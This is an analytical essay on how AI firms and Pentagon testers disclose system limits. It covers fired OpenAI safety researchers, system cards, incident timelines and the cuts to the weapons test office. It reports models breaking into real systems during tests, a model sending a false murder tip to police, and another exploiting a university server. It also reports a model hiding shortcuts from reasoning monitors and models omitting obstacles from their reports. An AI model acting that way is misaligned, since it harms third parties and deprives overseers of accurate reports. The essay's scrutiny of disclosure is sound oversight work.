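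OpenAI responded on October 9 that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. The company also told reporters that each had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in an internal memo, which the company gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

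### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Some of these statements are compatible. Balesni says he never shared intellectual property, and OpenAI says he mishandled sensitive information, which is a much broader category. Wang's explanation, as Forlini and NPR report it, covers why she still had access to the inbox but not what she opened or when. But the three also said they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, which conflicts with OpenAI's account.

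OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rule that each researcher broke. It also has not said whether using disappearing messages was itself a violation or only made its investigators suspicious. Redwood was one of the two organizations that OpenAI had given access to its records, so talking to a Redwood researcher was not strange in itself, but that doesn't mean Greenblatt was entitled to know how Astra worked.

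Astra's design helps explain why the two sides might describe the same conversation differently. If the design does make the model's reasoning harder to see, a competitor would want to know how it works, and anyone responsible for safety would want to know that it makes the model harder to monitor. A researcher could disclose that limit without revealing the design, by saying only that the new model reveals less of its reasoning. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from the materials he shared. If he succeeded, he disclosed a limit and kept the trade secret, but if he left in enough for an expert to work out the design, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to act. Only someone who reads the messages can tell which happened, and some of them no longer exist.

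The three had been open about their views. The summary in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. Their public letter mostly asked OpenAI to keep commitments it had already made. Despite the talk of leaks, the material they published themselves mainly expressed disagreement with the company's direction.

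On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They urged Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

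### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the same letter, the lawmakers cited the New York Times in writing that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the intrusion, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31 without mentioning these warnings, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

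If this account is right, the case is the closest AI parallel to the A-12 and Challenger. Employees reported a specific limit to people who could act on it, executives gave a launch date as their reason for going ahead, and the hazard turned out to be real. The company then left the warning out of its reply to Casar, a member of Congress. Whether that was selective disclosure depends partly on what he had asked in his earlier letter.

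OpenAI gave indirect support to the two employees on October 29, when it said that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the events, had flagged the intrusion more than 30 hours in advance. This suggests better monitoring could have given staff time to intervene. But the people who built the monitors already knew about the intrusion, and a monitor that raises an alarm every day would also have caught it. Readers would need to know how many false alarms the monitors raise in an ordinary week to judge the result.

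The lawmakers' account is thirdhand, and hindsight affects it as it did the A-12 estimates. The warnings are still easier to check than a resignation letter, because if the employees wrote them down, their messages and the executives' replies have dates.

A September 9 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. As METR's technical contact, Korbak may know more about this than almost anyone outside OpenAI's management, but his public complaint was about his dismissal.

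### Resignations in protest

People who resign in protest usually have more control over how their departure is described than people who are fired. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four prominent employees left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026 and publicly explained why. One wrote an op-ed for the New York Times. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes warning that "the world is in peril." The article acknowledges that their exact reasons varied but presents the departures as a single trend of safety staff leaving over ethics. Sharma's worry about the state of the world is serious, but it is different from a report that Anthropic had hidden a fault in a model.

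Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted much more attention, including from lawmakers. NPR reports that the Hugging Face intrusion contributed to the resignation and that Coxon gave dire warnings about where the technology was going. Coxon repeated the warning in testimony, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) links to a video that calls Coxon a whistleblower. But the intrusion happened at a rival company, which had announced it two months earlier. A forecast of where AI is heading is mainly an expert's judgment, and Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic could reach a different one from the same facts. People still working at AI companies also shared Coxon's view. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems,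 and some executives at those companies also favored slowing down.

The Google researcher Alex Turner resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Such an objection concerns whom a company should work for, and it can be justified even if no one misreported what a system can do.

Resignations like these provide little evidence about concealed limits, but they can prompt useful questions. A safety researcher who gives up a well-paid job probably means what they say, and a lawmaker may reasonably ask why they left and what they saw at work that outsiders have not seen.

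### What departures can and can't show

Staff who leave are not typical, because people who think their company handles risk badly are more likely to quit, and those who quit angry are more likely to write about it. Kokotajlo's estimate that half the AGI safety staff had left OpenAI means that about half had stayed. Some of them presumably thought the company was doing well enough, and others may have been afraid to speak or believed they could do more good inside. A confidential survey of the whole team would be far more informative than farewell letters.

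Someone dismissed for breaking a rule also has an obvious reason to claim retaliation, and the company has one to deny it. Wang and Balesni both called the stated grounds inadequate or pretextual, but neither could see OpenAI's evidence against the other two, and each knew the company's case only from a brief conversation.

OpenAI's vagueness about the dismissals is weak evidence against it. A company with a poor case would stay vague, but employers often say little about dismissals anyway, because of privacy rules and because their lawyers expect a lawsuit. If the three employees did reveal a model's design, a detailed explanation might reveal it again.

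All three worked on safety, which is less suspicious than it looks. Suppose that safety staff make up 5% of a company. If it dismissed three people at random, the chance that all of them would be safety staff is 1 in 8,000. But OpenAI investigated these three together over related contacts, which makes their dismissals more like one event than three, and the chance for one event is 1 in 20. Safety researchers also talk to outside organizations more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break a rule about information. And if the company had dismissed 60 people that year for similar violations, we would expect three of them to be safety staff by chance. OpenAI has not published that number, so Casar's question about other dismissals is a good one.

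### Telling retaliation from discipline

The strongest evidence would be a comparison with other employees. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if a product manager got only a warning for using disappearing messages to discuss an unreleased model with a friend at another company, and strong if OpenAI dismissed salespeople and engineers for the same thing.

OpenAI's position would be stronger if a written policy clearly banned such messages before September 2026, and weaker if the company wrote or reinterpreted the policy during the investigation. For Korbak, the key document would be his instructions for dealing with METR, because an employee whose job is to pass on internal information can only break a rule by going beyond what the company authorized.

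The order of events gives some support to each side. A news article reportedly triggered the investigation, and OpenAI dismissed the three employees a week before they published their letter, so the letter can't have been the cause. But they had already been arguing inside the company, and a search for a leak can easily become a search for reasons to remove troublesome people. Emails among the managers who chose these three for investigation would show whether the employees' views came up.

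It would also help to know whether OpenAI's reasons stayed the same. The three say they were given different reasons in private, while the company gave one general reason in public. Such a difference is a common sign of a pretext, but it would also be expected if the three had broken a broad policy in different ways. If OpenAI had given each of them a written explanation at the time, either side would have found it harder to change its story later. Disappearing messages also leave gaps in the record, so the researchers may have deleted the proof that they shared nothing secret.

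Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals may discourage disclosure. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, so a cautious employee will have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without discussing anyone's personnel file by telling staff, with examples, what they may share with evaluators and through which channels. To settle the dispute, the company and the three researchers could let a retired judge read the surviving messages and the records of similar cases, and publish only the conclusion.

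## What AI developers publish about the limits of their systems

Most of what outsiders know about an AI model's limits comes from documents its developer chose to publish, because few outsiders will ever read the company's internal messages. These documents show what the company was willing to admit and when, but readers can't tell what is missing unless someone else publishes it.

### System cards

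Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the safety tests the company ran before release, including tests for "reward hacking," in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. For the first time, Anthropic also included a detailed assessment of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another Anthropic card runs to more than 120 pages, with sections on whether the model could sabotage its users' work and on outside testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* explains how the company filtered the training data and which chips it used. Such details help researchers, but a hospital choosing a model would care more about when the model fails.

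The developer chooses which tests to run, how long to spend on them and how to word the results. If a card doesn't mention a test, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped it or ran it and disliked the outcome, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model.

Some documents openly argue for a conclusion. In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic argued that they posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm that people cause on purpose or lesser faults such as flattering the user. This narrow scope is reasonable, and an explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. But Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so the report is closer to advocacy than to an impartial judgment.

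Whether a model card appears on time can depend on how the company classifies the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card and called the release experimental. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities and limitations. Google replied that the model had been tested before release. In April it published a card that one AI governance expert called meager and worrisome. The same month, according to Fortune, OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model," while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August.

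OpenAI had a fair case for saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since the company already sold reasoning models that beat it on many benchmarks. A weaker model probably adds little to the worst risks, though it may still fail in its own ways. The problem is that OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, and therefore which ones it owes the public a report on. Mulloy's office at NASA had similar control over what counted as an anomaly.

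### Scores for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it discloses where its training data came from. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. It fell partly because the index had added new questions and scored companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. IBM scored 95 in December 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may insist on documentation before they buy. If that explains its score, patrons can also push a company toward disclosure.

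The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. A panel of experts grades companies from public documents and their answers to a survey. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or worse. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades had risen slightly since July, while Anthropic's had stayed the same. Grades could rise while the Stanford index fell because the panel also grades what companies do about risk.

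Neither index can measure how much a company knows and keeps to itself. A company gets credit for publishing an evaluation even if the evaluation was too short to find anything.

### Incidents after the card

A system card describes tests run before a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) assessed how safely the model worked on its own. Nine months later, the model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Companies report such failures in separate documents, and several from 2026 have dates that outsiders can compare.

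| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | September 9 |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July at the latest | September 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |

The first two incidents happened because Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills for several AI companies, ran exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems this way. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents.

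Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff discovered these in August while assembling records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It might not have learned of the fourth incident if it had not agreed to show its records to METR.

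Anthropic called its models' behavior misaligned but narrow, since they never strayed from the exercise they had been given and sometimes tried to stop. But it also reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. The company published that transcript, which is more useful than a summary because skeptics can look for a different explanation.

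Google handled its incidents differently. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found in a public repository in the other two. Irregular said it had notified all the affected AI companies in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents seven weeks later, when the Wall Street Journal was about to report them. Bot Mutiny, a small site that summarizes press coverage, reports in *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) that Google had not seen the episode as misalignment because, by its account, the model had mistaken real companies for the fictional one in the exercise and stopped when it found out. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, a Google security executive.

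Google had told the three companies about the break-ins, and they were the ones who most needed to know. Gemini's behavior may also have been milder than Claude's. But Google alone decided that the public should hear of an incident only if it counted as misalignment, and a warning about the test setup could have helped other developers regardless of why the model acted as it did.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of a patron, although it is unusually close because the companies had the same tester and similar accidents. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and Google's parent already had public shareholders, but the two companies also differ in how they think about safety and in how badly their models behaved.

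### The Philadelphia police tip

The police complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting" the false tip. By the dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. Nearly all the delay came from poor monitoring, and Anthropic could have withheld the news for at most nine days. But a company that would rather not know about a problem can still benefit from weak monitoring, so a short gap between discovery and disclosure isn't enough to establish candor.

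Staff had told the model to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that it had forbidden logins and purchases, among other things, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The model sent a false tip to the police, writing that it recalled someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

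The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, a model that could not reach a university's software tool found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact." It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are legitimate reasons for secrecy, but readers must rely on Anthropic's own account of the harm. The police, however, gave their own account and took the matter more seriously than Anthropic had.

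### Why a company would publish bad news

Other admissions from the same autumn involved no outside victim. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the reasoning was becoming less informative. A manager who punishes engineers for reporting faults can likewise end up with fewer reports and more hidden faults.

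OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, its two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This matters to customers because a user who isn't told about the missing file may rely on an incomplete answer. OpenAI put the admission where buyers would look, next to the good news that the models had taken fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

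Companies under commercial pressure have several reasons to publish the limits of their systems, one of which is that someone else may do it first. The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in some of the institute's tests. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) presented the company's own analysis of the nine runs out of 43 in which this had happened. The institute controlled the first publication, so Anthropic would have gained little by staying silent. Irregular's other clients were in a similar position after July 30, since any reporter could ask who else had used the firm.

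Companies may also disclose their systems' limits because a reputation for candor is valuable or because their staff demand openness, and the law now requires them to report some incidents. Their leaders may also believe that publishing is right, a view Anthropic says it holds.

Self-interest still affects which problems companies disclose. OpenAI could announce that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, and Google used its training error to explain why it normally avoids penalizing written reasoning. Problems that come with a remedy or support the company's policy are easier to publish. An admission would be most convincing if it revealed a serious fault that outsiders could not have discovered and the company did not yet know how to fix. Outsiders probably could not have discovered Google's training error, but it is less clear that admitting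 it hurt the company.

### Publication review

Most companies that employ researchers review their papers before release. They have good reason to, since a paper can reveal a trade secret or a customer's data, or give an attacker a usable method. The review also lets managers soften a finding that would embarrass the company.

In December 2020, Reuters reported unusually direct evidence that Google had pressed its researchers to describe its systems more favorably. The company had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and a senior manager told researchers writing about content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone." Their draft had warned that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead said that they could promote accurate information and fairness. Both statements may be true, so a reader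 of the final paper would have found nothing false in it. Google said at the time that its researchers published widely and that review helped them deal with difficult subjects.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same researcher said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming hostile to OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses and said it routinely publishes them. If reviewers also block criticism of competitors, they may be avoiding trouble in general rather than protecting one product.

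Published papers are a poor sample of what a laboratory knows. An auditor with the full review records could check whether the laboratory holds unflattering findings longer than flattering ones.

### Stock offerings

A company that sells shares to the public faces a different incentive, because it can be sued for failing to disclose a risk. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in an offering can recover losses if the registration statement omitted an important fact that the rules required it to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Elsewhere in securities law, the half-truth rule protects a company that says nothing at all about a subject, but it does not protect one that leaves a required fact out of a registration statement.

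The law is better at getting companies to mention a risk than to explain it. Listing one more risk has almost no downside for a company, so lawyers list everything, and a reader can't easily tell the remote risks from the likely ones. For example, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about action by the US government, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Companies also tend to write that something "could" happen when it already has.

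In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private user data. Its legal staff warned in a memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October. An appeals court let the investors' lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled it in 2024 for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing. Because the settlement came six years after the decision not to disclose, the risk of such a penalty may do little to sway a manager worried about next week's headlines.

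### What a developer knows about military use

A developer can publish only the limits it knows about, and a military customer may tell it very little. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, a targeting system built with Palantir's software, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

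Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. It is plausible that he did not know, because a developer may never see the questions or answers when its model runs on a classified network through another contractor's software. The developer can still disclose how often, in its own tests, the model misreads an image or relies on an old record, and which uses its contract allows.

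Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That may be correct, but while the Pentagon keeps the records, readers can conclude little from the lack of public evidence. Amodei's assurance about human decisions also leaves out how much time the human had. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a single team had approved them all, its review would have been a formality, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had over an hour for each target. Officers may also have checked many of the targets before the war. Only the military can say how many teams reviewed the targets and when.

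A developer that tells a military customer about a limit may be penalized for it. In February 2026 Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, for which he argued current AI was not reliable enough. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose and that a contractor should not set military policy. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was partly about who decides how the military uses AI, but other suppliers will have noticed what happened to a company that said its product was not ready for a military use.

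### The claim that companies exaggerate the danger

The evidence so far has been about teams that play down bad news, but critics of the AI industry often accuse companies of the opposite, exaggerating danger for profit. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Alarm can also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow but small competitors can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

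The idea has precedents. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs suggested that it had fewer than 25. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the decision brought the company a great deal of attention. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The company could reply that caution was still sensible, because nobody knew beforehand whether the model would be misused.

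Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Anthropic of alarmism on October 5, 2026, as the company prepared to list its shares. Stan reports that Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that the product might lead to their extinction. Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that it will kill everyone within a decade. He wanted Amodei to talk more about national security and how AI can improve people's lives.

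Anthropic had already answered the broader charge in 2025, when Amodei replied to Sacks' accusation. He said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that the California law the company supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* links Moreno's letter to a wider argument in Washington. The same Chinese financial site had reported in September that Amodei thought the industry had lied for too long, and that the risks were real but did not require shutting everything down.

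Moreno's question also has a financial answer. If AI kills everyone, no other investment will pay off either, so an investor comparing Anthropic's shares with a bank's can ignore that possibility. Talk of extinction may therefore deter a company's investors less than news that its model fails to mention missing files. This supports the critics, because it makes such talk weak evidence of candor.

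Warning about AI has become politically risky, though. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes resistance to the industry's warnings from the president and Congress. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that the president's allies were casting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism," and a month later Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, wrote that AI leaders were becoming a political liability. A company that wanted only to please the government would have changed its message. A company that keeps issuing warnings might still think they help it with investors, recruits or a future administration.

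According to 李, two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, cited press reports that the White House had drafted mandatory government testing of advanced models in May 2026 and made it voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The objections weaken the theory that these companies want rules to keep out competitors, because a company hoping to burden small rivals should have welcomed a compulsory test. Unless the draft was badly designed, they equally weaken the view that the companies act on their own warnings.

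A company can also exaggerate some risks while concealing others. Warning that a future model could overpower humanity implies that the company builds remarkable machines, while reporting that its current model sent a made-up tip to the police implies that it lacks control over the models it already has. A company influenced by its patrons might therefore talk freely about future dangers and say little about current failures, and counting its warnings would not reveal this.

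Private estimates would best separate the two hypotheses. If Anthropic's executives put the chance of disaster at 5% in internal documents while Amodei says 25% in public, he is exaggerating, and if they put it at 40%, he is playing it down. Statements to different audiences are easier to get. A company that alarms Congress about its systems but reassures customers in sales presentations is adjusting its story to the audience, whichever version is true.

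Outside measurement can settle narrower claims. When a developer warns that a model can break into well-defended networks, an independent evaluator can test it on some, and repeated failures would suggest that the warning was partly advertising. Evaluators can also score forecasts with dates, though Hubinger's would take ten years to check, and no one would survive to score it if the worst happened. Shorter-term predictions, such as how many serious incidents a company expects from its own models next year, would build a record much sooner.

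## Whom the testers answer to: the Pentagon's test office and evaluators of AI

An outsider can test a developer's claims only if someone pays for the work, provides access to the system and allows the results to be released. A patron who controls any one of these can weaken an evaluation without editing the report. In 1983 Congress tried to solve this problem for weapons by creating the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent tester inside the Pentagon. The office kept working for more than forty years, although the people running weapons programs often wanted less scrutiny, but in 2025 the defense secretary cut most of its staff. Evaluators of AI have much weaker legal protection than this office did.

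### Why Congress created the test office

An operational test shows whether ordinary troops can use a weapon in conditions close to combat. Before 1983, the service that wanted a weapon largely planned and judged these tests itself. Some soldiers and Marines in Vietnam died with M16 rifles that had jammed in combat. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that the military had known about problems with jamming and ammunition but did not fix them in its rush to get the rifle to troops. The Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, also did badly in tests. It reportedly aimed at the reviewing stand during a 1982 demonstration, but the Army still ordered it into production.

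The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office, according to an August 2026 letter to the defense secretary from Senator Warren's office (2026), which Representative Donald Norcross also signed. Two years after the vote, the defense secretary at the time canceled the Sergeant York after another round of tests. In 1986, Congress began to require live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see how it and its crew would hold up. Before then, Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armored troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

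The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so a secretary who dislikes a finding can't easily keep it from lawmakers. The office relies on the services' own test units to run most tests, and Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Responsible Statecraft that military testers "ultimately answer to the service." The law therefore bars a major program from starting its operational tests until the director has approved the plan, and from going beyond a small first production run until the director has reported on the results.

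Approving the test plan may be the office's more useful power, because a program manager who could choose the weather, the targets and the number of shots could get almost any weapon through an honestly run test. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, says its staff checked that the services had designed a test correctly, carried it out as designed and drawn conclusions the data supported.

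The office must also send Congress an unclassified report every year. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told the magazine that the press picks up this report and Congress pays attention to it. He called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly. LaPlante had been responsible for many of the programs that the office criticized, which makes his praise more convincing than a watchdog group's would be.

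### Two findings that contradicted the programs

In August 2016 the Air Force declared its first F-35 fighters ready for combat. A week later Michael Gilmore, the director of the test office, wrote in a memo that the program was "not on a path toward success" and was on course to miss its goal of delivering full combat capability by the planned end of development. Both statements could be true, because the Air Force had declared only an early, limited version ready. But a reader of the Air Force's announcement would not have expected the Pentagon to take until March 2024 to approve full-rate production, about five years later than it had planned in 2016.

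A year earlier, Gilmore had disagreed with the Navy about whether an underwater minehunting drone was becoming more reliable. The Navy had spent years trying to improve it and reported progress. Gilmore's office found no statistical evidence of improvement in recent tests, and concluded that reliability had stopped rising nearly a decade before. The Navy stopped buying the drone in 2016. The disagreement was over how to read test results, so requiring the Navy to hand over its data would not have revealed the problem unless someone who did not need the drone to succeed also analyzed the data.

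Both findings are well known because the office turned out to be right, so they can't show how often it was right. The quality of its work also depended on who led it. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports were highly informative under Gilmore and an earlier director, Tom Christie, but that others had since "defanged" most of them. By his account, the office was weakening well before anyone cut its staff.

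### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so fewer people lost their jobs than these figures suggest. Hegseth also ended all contractor support within seven days. One contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the raw test data, and for about two months the remaining staff could not get the data they needed.

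GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June review of the reorganization, found that the office's capacity to oversee testing had fallen. The office's action officers, who each assess particular weapons, told the auditors they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 authorized civilian posts, but unevenly. GAO counted nine posts in the cyber program, down from ten before the cuts, and five for land warfare, down from 19.

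The number of programs under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Some removals did not reduce scrutiny, because the programs had finished testing, merged with others or ended. The office removed other programs because it decided they no longer needed oversight, and a short-staffed office has an obvious reason to decide that. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to almost four.

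Many newer programs were never added to the list. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a fast track that lets programs skip some of the usual steps. Military Times (2026) reports that the list included 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. If a service can choose the track, it has some control over whether its weapon is independently tested, and it has the most reason to avoid independent testing when it doubts the weapon.

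The office also lost rank. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the career civil service, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. The reorganization gave their duties to less senior staff with no supervisory role. A general can more easily put off a junior official who asks for another ten test shots. The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027, in the text on Bill Sponsor, would require deputies from the Senior Executive Service again.

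GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Much of the support for this warning comes from the action officers, who naturally want a larger office, and GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. Such a case would have been hard to find because the cuts were only a year old and undiscovered faults aren't recorded. Researchers could eventually get better evidence by comparing how many serious faults turn up after delivery in programs that left the list and in similar ones that stayed, excluding programs that had already finished testing.

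### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued that the office slowed the delivery of good weapons by doing redundant work that the law did not require. The Pentagon said the cuts would return the office to the oversight role that Congress intended, and expected them to save $300 million a year. The case for the cuts has some merit, since the services have their own testers and the office had taken on extra jobs, such as promoting new testing technologies. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also run Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was useful but "burdensome," and that reducing its scope might make sense.

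The argument about speed is also serious, because a year of extra testing is a year in which troops fight with the older weapon, and some of them may die because of it. In November 2025 Hegseth said that the Pentagon would deliberately take more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in combat, according to Military Times. But independent assessments found that the office's testing did not cause undue delays or costs, according to Responsible Statecraft. Faults that troops discover in combat also take time to fix.

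The cuts save $300 million a year, or one dollar in 5,000 of the Pentagon's proposed $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Letting through one extra $3 billion mistake in ten years would wipe out the savings. The Pentagon may have calculated this, but Warren and Norcross complained that as of May 2026 it had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganization. The office had also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the changes affected its testing.

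Zacharias suspected another motive. He and another former official thought the Pentagon wanted to field new programs such as Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, very quickly. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias said. That motive would fit the incentives, but it is a guess about what Hegseth was thinking, and the order's stated reasons could have been sincere.

In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting head, Carroll Quade, defended the new direction, writing that the office had kept its objectivity and independence while supporting Hegseth's plan to speed up acquisition. Those aims can be compatible, because testers can help a program go faster by finding faults early. The smaller staff was also still producing assessments: the report runs to more than 340 pages and covers dozens of weapons, including the F-35. But Quade is badly placed to judge the office's independence,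 because his budget depends on the secretary.

### Whether the public reports have returned

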